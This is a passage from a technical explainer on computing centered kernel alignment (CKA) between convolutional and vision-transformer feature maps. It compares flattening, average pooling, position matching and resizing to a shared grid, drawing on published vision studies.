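Swapping the positions in every image only reorders the columns, which never affects CKA. Swapping them in image A alone changes the Gram matrix, because A becomes identical to B.

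### How published studies flattened their layers

The early papers leave this step implicit. Kornblith and colleagues define their input as a matrix of examples by neurons but never say how a convolutional layer becomes one. They do remark that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are training images, which makes sense only if every position counts as a separate neuron. The first layers of their Plain-10 network have 96 channels, far fewer than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but on a 32 × 32 grid each layer has 98,304 values per image.

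*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition and also doesn't describe the reshaping. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) state that they reshape each block's activations into a matrix with one row per sample (an image) before computing Gram matrices.

The code in notebook.community's *002 CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a tutorial for the older CCA method, instead treats positions as rows when the two grids match. The two layouts can give different scores, so when reproducing a published heatmap, it helps to check which one its code used.

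### Vision transformers and residual networks

Raghu and colleagues compared several vision transformers with two ResNets, the standard family of residual convolutional networks, to find out whether transformers and convolutional networks process images in the same way. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house dataset of about 300 million images.

This comparison is possible because CKA doesn't require feature maps to have the same grid size. For an image 224 pixels wide, the transformer ViT-L/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide and has a 14 × 14 grid in every layer, while ResNet-50's grid shrinks from 56 × 56 at the start of its first stage to 7 × 7 at the end of the network. For each score, the researchers sampled 10,240 images, computed CKA in batches of 1,024, and averaged over 20 repetitions. Using batches of 128, or a total of 2,560 images, made no noticeable difference.

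The heatmap comparing a ResNet's layers with each other split into stages, with low similarity between lower and higher layers. Similarity was high between almost all layers of a transformer, even between the bottom and the top of the network.

A comparison of layers across architectures showed that ResNets need more layers than vision transformers to reach a similar representation. Roughly the lowest 60 layers of ResNet-50 resembled the lowest 25 or so of ViT-B/32, a smaller transformer with 32-pixel patches. For the larger pair, ResNet-152 and ViT-H/14, the figures were 100 and 30. These counts include normalisation layers and hidden activations inside blocks, so they depend on the number of points sampled per block. The rest of the ResNet resembled roughly the next third of the transformer's layers, and the transformer's final third did not resemble any part of the ResNet very closely.

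Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference in the lower layers to attention. A convolution near the input covers only a small neighbourhood, whereas an attention layer has several heads that can each use information from anywhere in the image. Measurements on 5,000 images showed that the lowest transformer layers contain both local and global heads. The researchers then compared subsets of heads from the first block, ordered from most local to most global, with the lower ResNet layers. CKA fell steadily as the average attention distance grew. This supports the explanation better than the heatmaps alone do, because it isolates the part of the layer that should be responsible.

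They investigated the uniformity across transformer layers by retraining models without the shortcut connections in one block. The heatmap then split in two at that block, with little similarity between the layers before and after it. Removing the shortcuts from a block in the middle of the network reduced performance by 4%. Shortcuts therefore carry much of the representation from lower to higher layers.

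Raghu and colleagues give a weaker explanation for the top third of the transformer, suggesting that these layers mainly modify the class token, which the ResNet lacks. ViT-B/32 has 49 patch tokens for a 224-pixel image, so the class token is only one of 50 vectors in a fully flattened layer. It could lower the score much only if it varied far more across images than the patch tokens do.

The same study used CKA to examine how much training data each layer needs. It compared transformers trained on parts of JFT-300M with one trained on all of it. With 3% of the data, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the model trained on the full dataset, but the higher layers needed much more data, especially in the larger network.

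### Matching one position with each input patch

A high score between two flattened layers does not show whether position 12 still describes the part of the image it started from. To test this, Raghu and colleagues took the channel vector at one position in a model's last block, for many images, and computed its CKA with the pixels of each input patch in turn. In the notation above, with Yₜ holding the pixel values of patch t, these scores are one row of the terms in the double sum, each normalised separately. Plotting the scores for all patches gives a map of the image. A single bright spot at the original location means that the position is still linked to that part of the image.

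In the standard transformers, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, even in the last block. Tokens at the edge were also similar to other patches along the edge. ResNet positions were about equally similar to many patches, although earlier ResNet layers preserved location better.

Much of this contrast comes from the training method. A standard transformer classifies an image from its class token, so the patch tokens need not summarise the whole image. A ResNet classifies from the average of all positions, so training encourages each position to carry information about the image's class. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer with averaging instead of a class token, its tokens became clearly less localised.

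A separate test with linear classifiers gave consistent results. The researchers trained a classifier on each token separately, using ten ImageNet images per class. In the top layers, classifiers trained on single tokens from the ResNet or the averaging transformer predicted the class well, and one token from the averaging transformer worked about as well as all its tokens pooled. Classifiers trained on the standard transformer's patch tokens did poorly.

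Yu and Park repeated the localisation test on two newer networks. VMamba scans its feature map as a sequence in four directions, so each position can collect information from distant parts of the image, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of positions. MambaOut replaces the scan with 7 × 7 convolutions and classifies ImageNet photographs slightly more accurately (81.5% against VMamba's 81.3%). Both networks average over all positions before classifying.

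After training for classification, both networks showed weak localisation, as expected from the 2021 results. Yu and Park then fine-tuned them for segmentation, where the network must label every part of the image. VMamba's positions became much more selective for their own location, while MambaOut's barely changed. Ordinary CKA heatmaps showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning substantially changed VMamba's final stage, but MambaOut's representations stayed similar throughout.

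The segmentation results don't support treating the localisation map as a measure of how well a network can label locations. On ADE20K, a standard collection of labelled scenes, Yu and Park report a mean overlap between predicted and true regions of 47.9 for VMamba and 47.1 for MambaOut, a small gap for networks with such different maps. With the pretrained networks frozen and only a new segmentation head trained, MambaOut was ahead, at 40.7 against 40.2. A network can evidently keep usable information about location in a form that this test misses. Some of that information may lie in low-variance directions, to which linear CKA gives little weight.

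### Similarity between positions in the same layer

The same calculation can compare two positions within one layer. *RADIO1D* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2026) used it to study image encoders, including Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images alone, and Google's SigLIP2, which learns to match images with text. The study computed CKA between every pair of token positions on COCO photographs and averaged the scores for pairs of different positions.

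DINOv3 had the highest average and SigLIP2 the lowest. In DINOv3, tokens were especially similar to their horizontal and vertical neighbours. Neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike, so tokens that describe their own surroundings will also vary together. Heinrich and colleagues call DINOv3's representation highly redundant, but consider the redundancy useful for tasks such as segmentation. In SigLIP2, three tokens at fixed positions stood out from the rest, and each worked unusually well for classifying the whole image.

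Training an encoder together with a language model reduced this redundancy. In C-RADIOv4, an encoder that resembles DINOv3 in this respect, the average fell from 0.281 to 0.035. Heinrich and colleagues also tried to reduce redundancy deliberately by adding the average CKA between positions as a penalty during the training of RADIO1D, their own encoder. The penalty pushed the average close to zero but brought no measurable benefit in segmentation, and the correlations between positions returned when they removed it. They left it out of the final training recipe. (One equation in their appendix squares the norms in the denominator, but the pseudocode uses the usual formula.)

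These averages also matter for flattened comparisons, because the squared norm ‖XᵀX‖² in the denominator of CKA is a sum over all pairs of positions in one layer. If a layer has 256 positions that contribute equally, pairs of different positions supply 99% of that sum when their average CKA is 0.281, and 90% even when it is 0.035. On a large grid, a flattened score can therefore depend mostly on variation that many positions share, and only slightly on detail confined to one patch.

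### Costs and objections

Flattening the output of ResNet-50's first stage, a 56 × 56 grid with 256 channels, gives a vector of 802,816 values per image. Storing these vectors for 10,240 images takes about 33 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Memory is still manageable, because the Gram matrix for a batch of 1,024 images has only about a million entries, and a program can compute it by summing over positions one at a time, without holding the whole flattened matrix. Long vectors also raise the score that unrelated layers get by chance.

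Klabunde and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that a measure that ignores the order of features also ignores the order of positions when maps are flattened. CKA would not change if the grid were scrambled in the same way for every image, even if each channel were scrambled differently. Their survey suggests treating positions as rows instead, so that only the channels can be reordered without changing CKA.

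The stripe example shows that flattening still registers a feature that moves in some images and not in others, so it distinguishes a layer that tracks location from one that doesn't. However, it doesn't show whether two layers keep the same information in the same place. Two networks whose maps are mirror images of each other would score 1. This is acceptable for many comparisons across architectures. When it isn't, computing CKA between individual positions, as in the localisation test, can show whether the locations match.

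CKA can also understate the similarity between layers of different types. In a residual network that Kornblith and colleagues examined, activations taken after the shortcut addition resembled one another but not the activations from inside the blocks. CKA heatmaps of vision transformers have a similar grid pattern. Scale alone can cause part of such a difference. In the translation models described earlier, just multiplying each channel by a constant changed how often linear CKA found the matching layer but did not affect CCA's accuracy.

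Kornblith and colleagues count scale as part of the representation, so this is not an error by their standard. But it means that a low score between, for example, a normalisation layer and a block output is poor evidence that the two hold different information. The remedy is to compare activations from the same point in each block, as Yu and Park did by using only block outputs.

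## Leaving location out of the comparison: average pooling and matched positions

*Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (Wald, Ulrich and colleagues, 2024) argues that a similarity score should treat two photographs of a cat as alike even if the cat is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An object's position changes neither what people recognise nor what a classifier predicts, so in their view it shouldn't change the Gram matrix either. Flattening the feature maps makes the Gram matrix depend on position, because it multiplies only vectors at the same position.

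For two images with S positions each, the affinity matrix is the S × S table of inner products between every position in one image and every position in the other. Flattening sums the diagonal of this matrix, and global average pooling sums all its entries. The method that Wald and colleagues propose picks one entry from each row and column so that the chosen entries have the largest possible sum.

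### Global average pooling

Pooling shrinks the grid to a single position, the mean. The inner product of two means x̄ᵢ and x̄ⱼ is

x̄ᵢ · x̄ⱼ = (1/S²) Σₛ Σₜ xᵢ(s) · xⱼ(t)

The factor 1/S² cancels in CKA. In the stripe example, swapping left and right in image A alone lowers the flattened score to 0.63 but leaves the pooled score at 1. For the first stage of ResNet-50, pooling also cuts the 33 gigabytes that flattening needs to about 10 megabytes.

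The price is that pooling forgets which features occurred together. Suppose a layer has four channels, for red, blue, circle and square, and two positions. The first image has a red circle on the left and a blue square on the right. Its similarity to a second image, before centring, depends on the method:

| Second image | Same position (flattening) | All pairs (pooling) | Best one-to-one pairing |
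|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The objects trade places | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The objects trade colours | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Average pooling gives the same features for a red circle and a blue square as for a blue circle and a red square, unless the layer has a channel for a combination of colour and shape. Kernels for comparing graphs such as molecules can likewise either sum the similarities of all pairs of parts or use the best one-to-one assignment between parts (Kriege, Giscard and Wilson, 2016, *On Valid Optimal Assignment Kernels and Applications to Graph Classification*).

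Römer and Dickscheid (2026), in *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, used pooled vectors to study video transformers trained in separate blocks. Ordinary training sends an error signal from the output back through every layer. They instead split a 12-layer transformer into four or six blocks and trained each block to reconstruct the hidden 90% of a clip, with no error signal passing between blocks. They computed linear CKA between successive blocks on about 1,100 clips from UCF101, a collection of human action videos. For each clip, they averaged the 128 tokens into one row of 192 or 384 values, depending on the model.

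In the larger model, CKA between successive blocks stayed above 0.98 under blockwise training, while ordinary training gave about 0.9 between the first two blocks. In the smaller model, blockwise training gave the lower score between the first two blocks. Where CKA between successive blocks was very high, the later block was almost no better than the earlier one at finding other clips of the same action, and sometimes worse. This supports the researchers' interpretation that the later blocks mostly preserve the geometry of their input.

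Römer and Dickscheid also measured how similar tokens from the same clip were to one another, which average pooling hides. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the mean (0.5, 0.5), and so do two tokens that both equal (0.5, 0.5), although the first pair is perpendicular and the second identical. In the first block of the smaller model, tokens from the same clip were more similar under blockwise training than under ordinary training. In another test, they blanked out all but one patch of a clip showing moving stripes. From the second block on, the blockwise models lost a larger share of their accuracy than the ordinarily trained models, which suggests that the blockwise models spread information over more patches.

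Pooled scores also need a baseline. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) compares eight encoders for satellite radar images, pretrained on between 0% and 100% of the available data. It pools each map to 384 values, rescales the channels to equal variance, and uses debiased CKA, which corrects for the upward error that small samples cause. An encoder with random weights scores about 0.65 to 0.70 against the fully trained one, which the paper attributes to the structure that convolutions impose on any input. On one test set, the score against the fully trained encoder was 0.807 for the encoder trained on 10% of the data, fell to 0.733 and 0.726 at 25% and 50%, and rose to 0.855 at 75%. The dip, which the paper does not explain, brings two trained encoders close to the level of an untrained one.

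Average pooling is easiest to justify at the end of a ResNet, where the network itself averages over positions. In earlier layers, the spatial arrangement of features that pooling discards still affects the output.

### Shifting one map over the other

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) counts two layers as equivalent if a circular shift of the spatial grid, together with a rotation of the channels, turns one into the other. It allows the shift because shifting the input of a convolutional layer shifts its output by the same amount, provided that the window moves one step at a time and the edges wrap around, so that whatever leaves on the right re-enters on the left. The paper does not use CKA but measures the distance or angle that remains after the best shift and rotation. On a toy dataset of stacked handwritten digits, this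 measure treated a shifted picture as equivalent to the original but not a scrambled one, while a flattened measure treated both as equivalent.

An h × w grid has h × w circular shifts, and a brute-force search fits a separate rotation for each, so a 16 × 16 grid needs 256 fits instead of one. Williams and colleagues found that the best shift was usually close to zero. In their large experiments, they skipped the search and compared matching positions without shifting either feature map.

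This method applies the same shift to every image. It can align two networks whose maps are offset from each other, but it can't match a cat on the left with a cat on the right, because the cat moves in some images and not in others. Wald and colleagues describe shift matching differently, with a separate shift for each pair of images, which would solve that problem. Even then, a shift moves the whole map, so if the cat changes sides and the sofa doesn't move, no single shift aligns both. Wald and colleagues add that networks can learn to ignore rotations, mirror images and other changes that no shift can undo.

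### Pairing positions by content

Their own method allows any rearrangement of the positions, chosen afresh for each pair of images. It first computes the affinity matrix. Here is one for two images with three positions each:

| | Image j, position 1 | Image j, position 2 | Image j, position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image i, position 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Image i, position 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Image i, position 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

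Flattening gives 1 + 8 + 2 = 11. Matching instead uses the one-to-one pairing with the largest total, and finding that pairing is called the assignment problem. Here the best pairing gives 8 + 8 + 5 = 21. Taking the largest entry first, the 9, would rule out both 8s and limit the total to 15. The best total becomes the entry for images i and j in a new Gram matrix, which can go into the CKA formula like any other. Because the pairing is between images within one layer, the two layers that CKA compares can still have different grid sizes.

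There are too many pairings to try them all, since 256 positions allow more than 10⁵⁰⁰. Wald and colleagues note that standard algorithms can still solve the problem exactly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of positions. They also mistakenly call the problem NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient exact method is likely to exist. The difficulty is that the computation has to be repeated for every pair of images.

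To save time, they sort the positions of each image by the length of their vectors, cut the sorted lists into batches, and find the best pairing within each batch. They timed this on a single processor core with activations from a ResNet-101, and measured how much of the best achievable similarity each method captured:

| Positions | Exact pairing, time per image pair | Batches of 512, time per image pair | Share captured by batches of 512 | Share captured by same-position comparison |
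|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4.26 ms | 4.57 ms | 100% | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 69.6 ms | 37.1 ms | 98.6% | 67.0% |
| 4,096 | 1.52 s | 171 ms | 96.8% | 57.9% |

A batch of 250 images contains 31,375 pairs, counting each image with itself. With 4,096 positions per image, matching positions exactly for all these pairs would take about 13 hours on one core, while the approximation would take an hour and a half. Wald and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for the 65,536 positions that a segmentation network's output can have.

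### Crops, retrieval and predictions

The first experiment tested whether matching can identify shifted crops of the same image. Wald and colleagues cut two 64 × 64 crops from each 84 × 84 picture, one from the upper left and one from the lower left, which shared more than two thirds of their pixels. They passed ten such pairs through a ResNet-18 and computed similarities with an RBF kernel. Same-position comparison gave overlapping crops low similarity in every layer but the last, where it rose slightly. With matching, overlapping crops were clearly more similar than other pairs at every depth. Matching also worked better in a vision transformer, although similarities there were lower overall and changed differently with depth, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

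They then used the similarities to search for images. EgoObjects is a collection of video frames that show the same scenes from different angles, so the same objects turn up in different parts of the picture. For each of 2,000 query images, the researchers retrieved the most similar of 5,000 others, excluding frames from the same video. They scored the result by F1, which is 1 if the two images contain the same objects and drops with every missing or extra one. With cosine similarity, the results were:

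| Model | Same position | Matched positions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPSeg (CLIP adapted for segmentation) | 0.280 | 0.835 |
| SAM (Meta's segmentation model) | 0.614 | 0.804 |
| BiT-50 (a ResNet trained by Google) | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| CLIP | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| DINOv2 | 0.827 | 0.876 |

Matching helped every model, and helped the two segmentation models most. For most models the advantage shrank as the collection grew, probably because a larger collection is more likely to contain an image with the right objects in the right places. For DINOv2, the advantage fell from 0.075 with 2,500 images to 0.032 with 10,000.

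On Cityscapes, whose street scenes mostly contain the same kinds of objects, the differences were small. With the plain inner product, which linear CKA uses, matching improved retrieval for two models, left it unchanged for one, and made it slightly worse for the other two.

These experiments show that comparing features only at the same position can hurt retrieval badly, but they don't show that matching positions is worth the extra computation. Wald and colleagues acknowledge that practical retrieval systems usually compare one global vector per image, and they did not test against such a system. Pooled vectors also ignore location, and comparing them takes almost no computation.

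A third experiment tested whether images that look similar to a classifier's last hidden layer also receive similar predictions. The researchers measured how much the predictions differed, so the expected correlation was negative. Across seven classifiers and three kernels, matching moved the correlation in that direction in 19 of 21 cases. But the correlations were weak. The strongest was −0.326, for ResNet-18 with cosine similarity, compared with −0.276 without matching. The advantage of matching was less consistent when they used rank correlation.

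### What matching does to CKA

Matching raises the entries of the Gram matrix by factors that vary a lot from one pair of images to the next, so it can change CKA, which would stay the same if every entry rose by the same factor. Wald and colleagues computed the Gram matrix with and without matching from the same layer's activations, and compared the two versions by CKA. The score was below 1, and lowest in the early layers, where the grids are largest.

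To test whether the choice of method would change the conclusions of a researcher who uses one method throughout, they also recomputed whole heatmaps of CKA between layers. When they compared the layers of a ResNet with one another on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, matching positions changed CKA by −0.2 to +0.2. The direction of the change depended on the dataset and the layer. On CIFAR-100, the first layers became less similar and the middle and later ones more similar. On Tiny-ImageNet, the early layers became more similar and the middle ones less similar. On ImageNet, similarity mostly rose.

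Between different networks trained on CIFAR-100, the changes in score ranged from −0.175 to +0.025. Most scores fell, with the largest drops in high-resolution layers, while those of deeper layers hardly changed. One possible explanation is that two networks given the same photographs also receive the same layout in each, and same-position comparison counts this shared layout as similarity.

Wald and colleagues call these changes modest, which is fair for a heatmap's overall pattern. But a difference of 0.175 is larger than many of the differences between layers or training methods that researchers interpret. In the video transformer study, for example, the main contrast was between about 0.9 and 0.98.

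### Objections to matching

A one-to-one pairing must include every position, even those without a good match. Once the cats are matched, a patch of sky is paired with whatever is left, and the total includes that product too. Matching by content can also mix up the left and right paws of the same animal, because their vectors are so similar.

Choosing the best of many pairings also inflates the similarity of unrelated images. Suppose a layer has a single channel, and two images fill its grid with independent random values from the same distribution. The best pairing matches the values in order of size, so on a large grid the two images are nearly as similar to each other as to themselves. More channels weaken the effect. For independent Gaussian noise with S positions and c channels, the matched similarity of two unrelated images averages at most √(2 ln S / c) of an image's similarity to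 itself. This limit is 51% for 4,096 positions with 64 channels, and 10% for 16 positions with 512 channels. Real activations are not noise, but the bias may be largest in early layers, which have many positions and few channels. Some of the gap between 57.9% and 100% in the timing experiment may therefore come from the search and not from objects in different places.

Linear CKA cannot fall below 0, because its Gram matrices contain inner products of actual vectors. *The optimal assignment kernel is not positive definite* (Vert, 2008) proves with a small counterexample that best-pairing totals need not be the inner products of any set of vectors. The counterexample also applies to feature maps. Take four channel vectors A, B, C and D, arranged like the corners of a square. Each has inner product 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0.25 with the opposite corner. Six images with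 two positions each can hold the six possible pairs of these vectors, one pair per image. No six vectors can have the best-pairing totals between these images as their inner products, because the distances those totals imply contradict one another.

Centring does not fix this. If a second layer has one feature, which separates the two diagonal pairs (AC and BD) from the four sides, its CKA with the matched Gram matrix is −0.09. CKA also can no longer be interpreted as agreement between linear decoders, because there are no features for a decoder to use. Vert points out that such kernels often work well in practice, and that the problem may not arise on a given dataset. Kriege and colleagues proved that it cannot arise under the strict condition that no third part is more similar to both members of a pair than they are to each other. Plain inner products do not satisfy this condition. For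 example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have inner product 0, but each has inner product 1 with (1, 1).

Location also matters for detection and segmentation, and networks can differ in how well they locate objects. Ranasinghe (2023), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision Language Models*, found that CLIP has little ability to identify which part of an image contains which object. A modified version, CLIPpy, labels regions much as human annotators do, although it was trained without segmentation data. Pooled vectors omit the spatial arrangement that these labels depend on.

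Leaving out location also doesn't remove every difference that is irrelevant to what a network does. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs allow many functionally equivalent codes, whose similarity matrices can look quite different. Training noise alone can make a network drift from one such code to another.

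Wald and colleagues do not recommend a particular Gram matrix for comparing models with CKA, because hardly any benchmark can show that one similarity measure is better than another. They consider the best-known benchmark, the layer-matching test, shallow. A broader benchmark, ReSi, has since tested more than 20 measures on vision, language and graph models, and Klabunde and colleagues report that none did well on every test.

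## Treating positions as samples: feature maps resized to a shared grid

Wald and colleagues' affinity matrix holds the inner products between positions in two different images. Computing the same kind of matrix for a single image against itself shows which of its regions a network represents similarly. Some researchers think these within-image similarities are the right thing to compare.

*DINORANKCLIP* (2026) shows such a table for a photograph of a bird, computed from DINOv3's patch tokens. The table has distinct blocks for the head, the body and the background. These blocks were preserved in a small network trained to imitate relations between tokens, but not in one trained to imitate the tokens themselves. *GramLoop* (2026), a method for labelling image regions with DINOv3, argues more generally that the features of individual patches may change as long as the relations among all patches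 stay the same.

Linear CKA can compare two such tables if positions are the rows. For one image with S positions, X is an S × p matrix and its Gram matrix is S × S. Each row of X must correspond to the same part of the image as the same-numbered row of Y, so feature maps with different grids have to be resized to a shared grid.

### How the meaning of the score changes

When the rows are positions from a single image i, centring subtracts the mean of that image's position vectors, x̄ᵢ, which is the vector that global average pooling keeps. A pooled score and a one-image score therefore use separate parts of the feature map. Anything a layer encodes equally at every position, such as whether the photograph was taken at night, does not affect the one-image score.

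A researcher can also stack the positions of many images into one long matrix. Centring then subtracts the overall mean x̄, and the matrix XᵀY in the numerator splits into two parts:

XᵀY = Σᵢ Σₛ (xᵢ(s) − x̄ᵢ)(yᵢ(s) − ȳᵢ)ᵀ + S Σᵢ (x̄ᵢ − x̄)(ȳᵢ − ȳ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ(s) is the channel vector at position s before centring. The first sum contains the variation within images and the second contains the variation between image means, so the stacked version mixes the two.

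A small example shows how far the layouts can disagree. Take four pictures, each with four positions in a row, and a layer with one channel. Pictures A and B have an object at the first position, and pictures C and D at the second. The layer gives 1 at the object and 0 elsewhere. Its CKA with two altered copies is:

| Altered copy | Images as rows, flattened | Positions of one image as rows | Positions of all images as rows |
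|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture mirrored left to right | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| −1 instead of 1 for dark objects (in B and D) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Mirroring every picture leaves the flattened score at 1, as in the stripe example. But the two layers now single out different regions, so both scores with positions as rows are low. The second copy has a one-image score of 1 because each picture still has the same region set apart from the rest. But the relations between pictures have changed, because A and B have identical maps in the original layer and opposite maps in the copy.

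Two networks can therefore have a high one-image score even if they disagree completely about which pictures are similar. But this layout avoids the problem that Klabunde and colleagues raised with flattening, because scrambling the positions in only one of the two maps now changes the score.

### From SVCCA to interpolation

Researchers treated positions as samples before anyone applied CKA to neural networks. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares convolutional layers in two ways. For two versions of the same layer, for example at different points in training, it counts every pixel coordinate of every image as a datapoint. For different layers, it flattens the maps, because the image patches that neurons in different layers receive have "no natural correspondence". Flattening also allows it to compare grids of different sizes without resizing them. The Fourier transform in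 the method only speeds up the calculation.

Resizing came up earlier in a different kind of test. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) tested whether the first layers of one network could replace those of another. They joined the two parts with a stitching layer, a bank of linear filters trained to translate one network's channels into the other's. The filters treat every position alike, so the two grids have to match, and Lenc and Vedaldi note that the features may need downsampling or upsampling if the grids differ.

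The intact network had a top-1 error of 43% on ImageNet. Stitching in layers from another ImageNet network left the error at 43% when the join came after the first convolutional layer, but raised it to 50% when the join came after the fifth. Without a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%. These results show whether one network can use another's features after a linear transformation, not how similar the two sets of features are.

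The tutorial on notebook.community resizes feature maps and treats each spatial position as a row. It belongs to Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a code repository for SVCCA and a follow-up paper. Its rule for matching grids is looser than the 2017 rule because it also covers comparisons between different layers. For a 16 × 16 layer and an 8 × 8 layer, it suggests either average pooling or enlarging the smaller map by linear interpolation. Interpolation gives both layers 256 rows per image.

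The tutorial computes CCA, but the same matrices work for CKA. It mentions that there are many kinds of interpolation but does not explore their effects. The 2017 concern about correspondence remains, because interpolation gives both layers the same number of rows but does not make the neurons in matching rows respond to the same patch.

### Two encoders on a 16 × 16 grid

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the full procedure for CKA in *Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield*. They study BAGEL, a model that interprets and edits images and encodes each input picture twice. A SigLIP2 vision transformer produces tokens for understanding the picture. The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) from the image generator FLUX produces a compressed version from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. BAGEL maps both outputs into its language model's input space, so all the vectors have the same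 length D, but the two grids differ in size.

For one picture of 512 × 512 pixels, the comparison has five steps:

1. Put each encoder's tokens back on their original grid, with D channels at each position.
2. Resize both grids to 16 × 16 by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new vector as a weighted average of the nearest old ones.
3. List the 256 positions of each grid in the same order, which gives two 256 × D matrices.
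4. Subtract from each column its mean over the 256 positions.
5. Compute the two 256 × 256 Gram matrices and take their cosine.

Each row now represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Neighbouring positions are correlated, so the 256 rows are not independent samples. The paper's formula centres the Gram matrices a second time, which does not change the result, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The constant prevents division by zero when a picture is so uniform that every position gets the same vector.

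The result is one score per picture, and Tan and colleagues plot the distribution. They interpret a high score as a sign that the two encoders represent the spatial relations within the picture similarly. This fits the procedure, because the channels of one encoder don't have to match those of the other in meaning. The scores don't measure whether the encoders would group a collection of pictures in the same way.

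### What the grid-size test measured

Tan and colleagues also varied the size of the shared grid, but they did not report how the CKA values changed. The test concerned the paper's main purpose, altering photographs almost invisibly so that BAGEL fails to edit them. Lowering the CKA between the encoders is one of three goals that guide the alteration.

FID, which measures how much the edits of altered photographs differ from the edits of the originals, stayed high at every grid size. Tan and colleagues' Und-Score, the percentage of an instruction's requirements that the edited picture meets, stayed close to zero. They concluded that their method is largely insensitive to grid size, and chose 16 × 16 to balance effectiveness against the amount of computation.

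This is good evidence about the protection, but it doesn't show that a CKA of 0.6 on a 16 × 16 grid would also be 0.6 on an 8 × 8 or 32 × 32 grid. The optimisation uses only the direction in which the score falls, so the values could differ a lot between grids without affecting the outcome. The other two goals, which push each encoder's output away from its original value, also contribute to the protection. In a separate test without the CKA goal, the Und-Score for one instruction was 43.68, compared with 100 for unaltered photographs and 0 for the full method. An Und-Score already near zero can't fall much further, so it would barely show an improvement at another grid size.

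Anyone using the 16 × 16 procedure as a measurement therefore has to check separately whether its results are stable, by computing CKA for the same pictures on several grids.

### Tokens as rows within one model

Comparing layers of one transformer usually needs no resizing, because the number of tokens stays the same. *VISion On Request* (Bulat, Baldrati and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that receives pictures as visual tokens. It computed CKA between every pair of layers, using the visual tokens as rows.

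On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, CKA stayed above 0.9, so the layers hardly changed the relations between visual tokens. On DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, CKA dropped to 0.6. The heatmap also showed clusters of layers, which Bulat and colleagues interpret as stages in which the model refines visual information.

The two datasets differ in their pictures as well as their questions, so the CKA values alone can't show that harder questions cause the extra refinement. A second experiment more directly supports the claim that the two tasks need different amounts of visual processing. When Bulat and colleagues removed all visual tokens from random subsets of layers, performance stayed high on ScienceQA but dropped sharply on DocVQA.

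### Patch relations as a training target

Several methods train one network to reproduce another's patch relations. *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses CKA to train a small student network to imitate a larger teacher network. For image classification, the method flattens each feature map and treats each image as a row.

Object detectors usually train on much smaller batches, sometimes only two or four images per processor, and CKA computed from so few images tells us little. With two images, centring turns the two rows of each feature matrix into v and −v, so all Gram matrices are proportional and linear CKA is 1 whichever layers are compared.

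Zhou and colleagues therefore cut each feature map into patches and use the patches as rows. They compute a separate CKA for each channel, then average the scores over channels. Each row lists one channel's values at every position in the patch, for every image in the batch, whereas the columns in the BAGEL comparison are channels.

Channel 5 of the student thus has to match channel 5 of the teacher, so the score now depends on the order of channels. This need not matter for distillation, because a student can learn the teacher's order during training, but it makes the measure a poor choice for comparing two networks trained separately.

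For one pair of detectors, the teacher reached an average precision of 41.0 and the student, trained on its own, reached 37.4. CKA without patches lowered the student's result to 36.4, while the patch version raised it to 40.3. Cutting maps into patches also improved three other distillation methods by 0.4 to 3.0 points, so part of the gain does not come from CKA. In image classification, the patch version did very badly when teacher and student had different architectures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the features being less similar, but the channel-by-channel comparison may also have contributed.

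*DINOv3* (2025), the technical report on Meta's encoder, describes a close relative of one-image CKA. As training went on, the encoder kept improving at classification, but its segmentation results declined after about 200,000 steps. Over the same period, more and more irrelevant patches became similar to any given patch. The remedy, called Gram anchoring, pulls each image's patch Gram matrix towards the one from an earlier version of the network. It minimises

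‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖² = ‖XXᵀ‖² + ‖YYᵀ‖² − 2⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩

where the rows of X and Y are patch vectors scaled to length 1. The last term contains the inner product that CKA uses, but Gram anchoring skips the centring and does not divide by the norms. It can therefore respond to a shared offset that CKA would remove.

The improved form of Gram anchoring also involves resizing, because the earlier network receives the picture at twice the resolution. A 512-pixel picture gives it a 32 × 32 grid, and bicubic interpolation, which draws on more neighbours than bilinear, reduces this to the 16 × 16 grid that the current network computes from 256 pixels. The reduced map kept the cleaner patch relations of the larger one, and segmentation on ADE20K improved by a further 2 points. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, likewise gives its reference network a higher-resolution view. Resizing helps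 in these cases because averaging smooths out erratic patches, but in a measurement such as CKA, the same smoothing alters the feature maps being compared.

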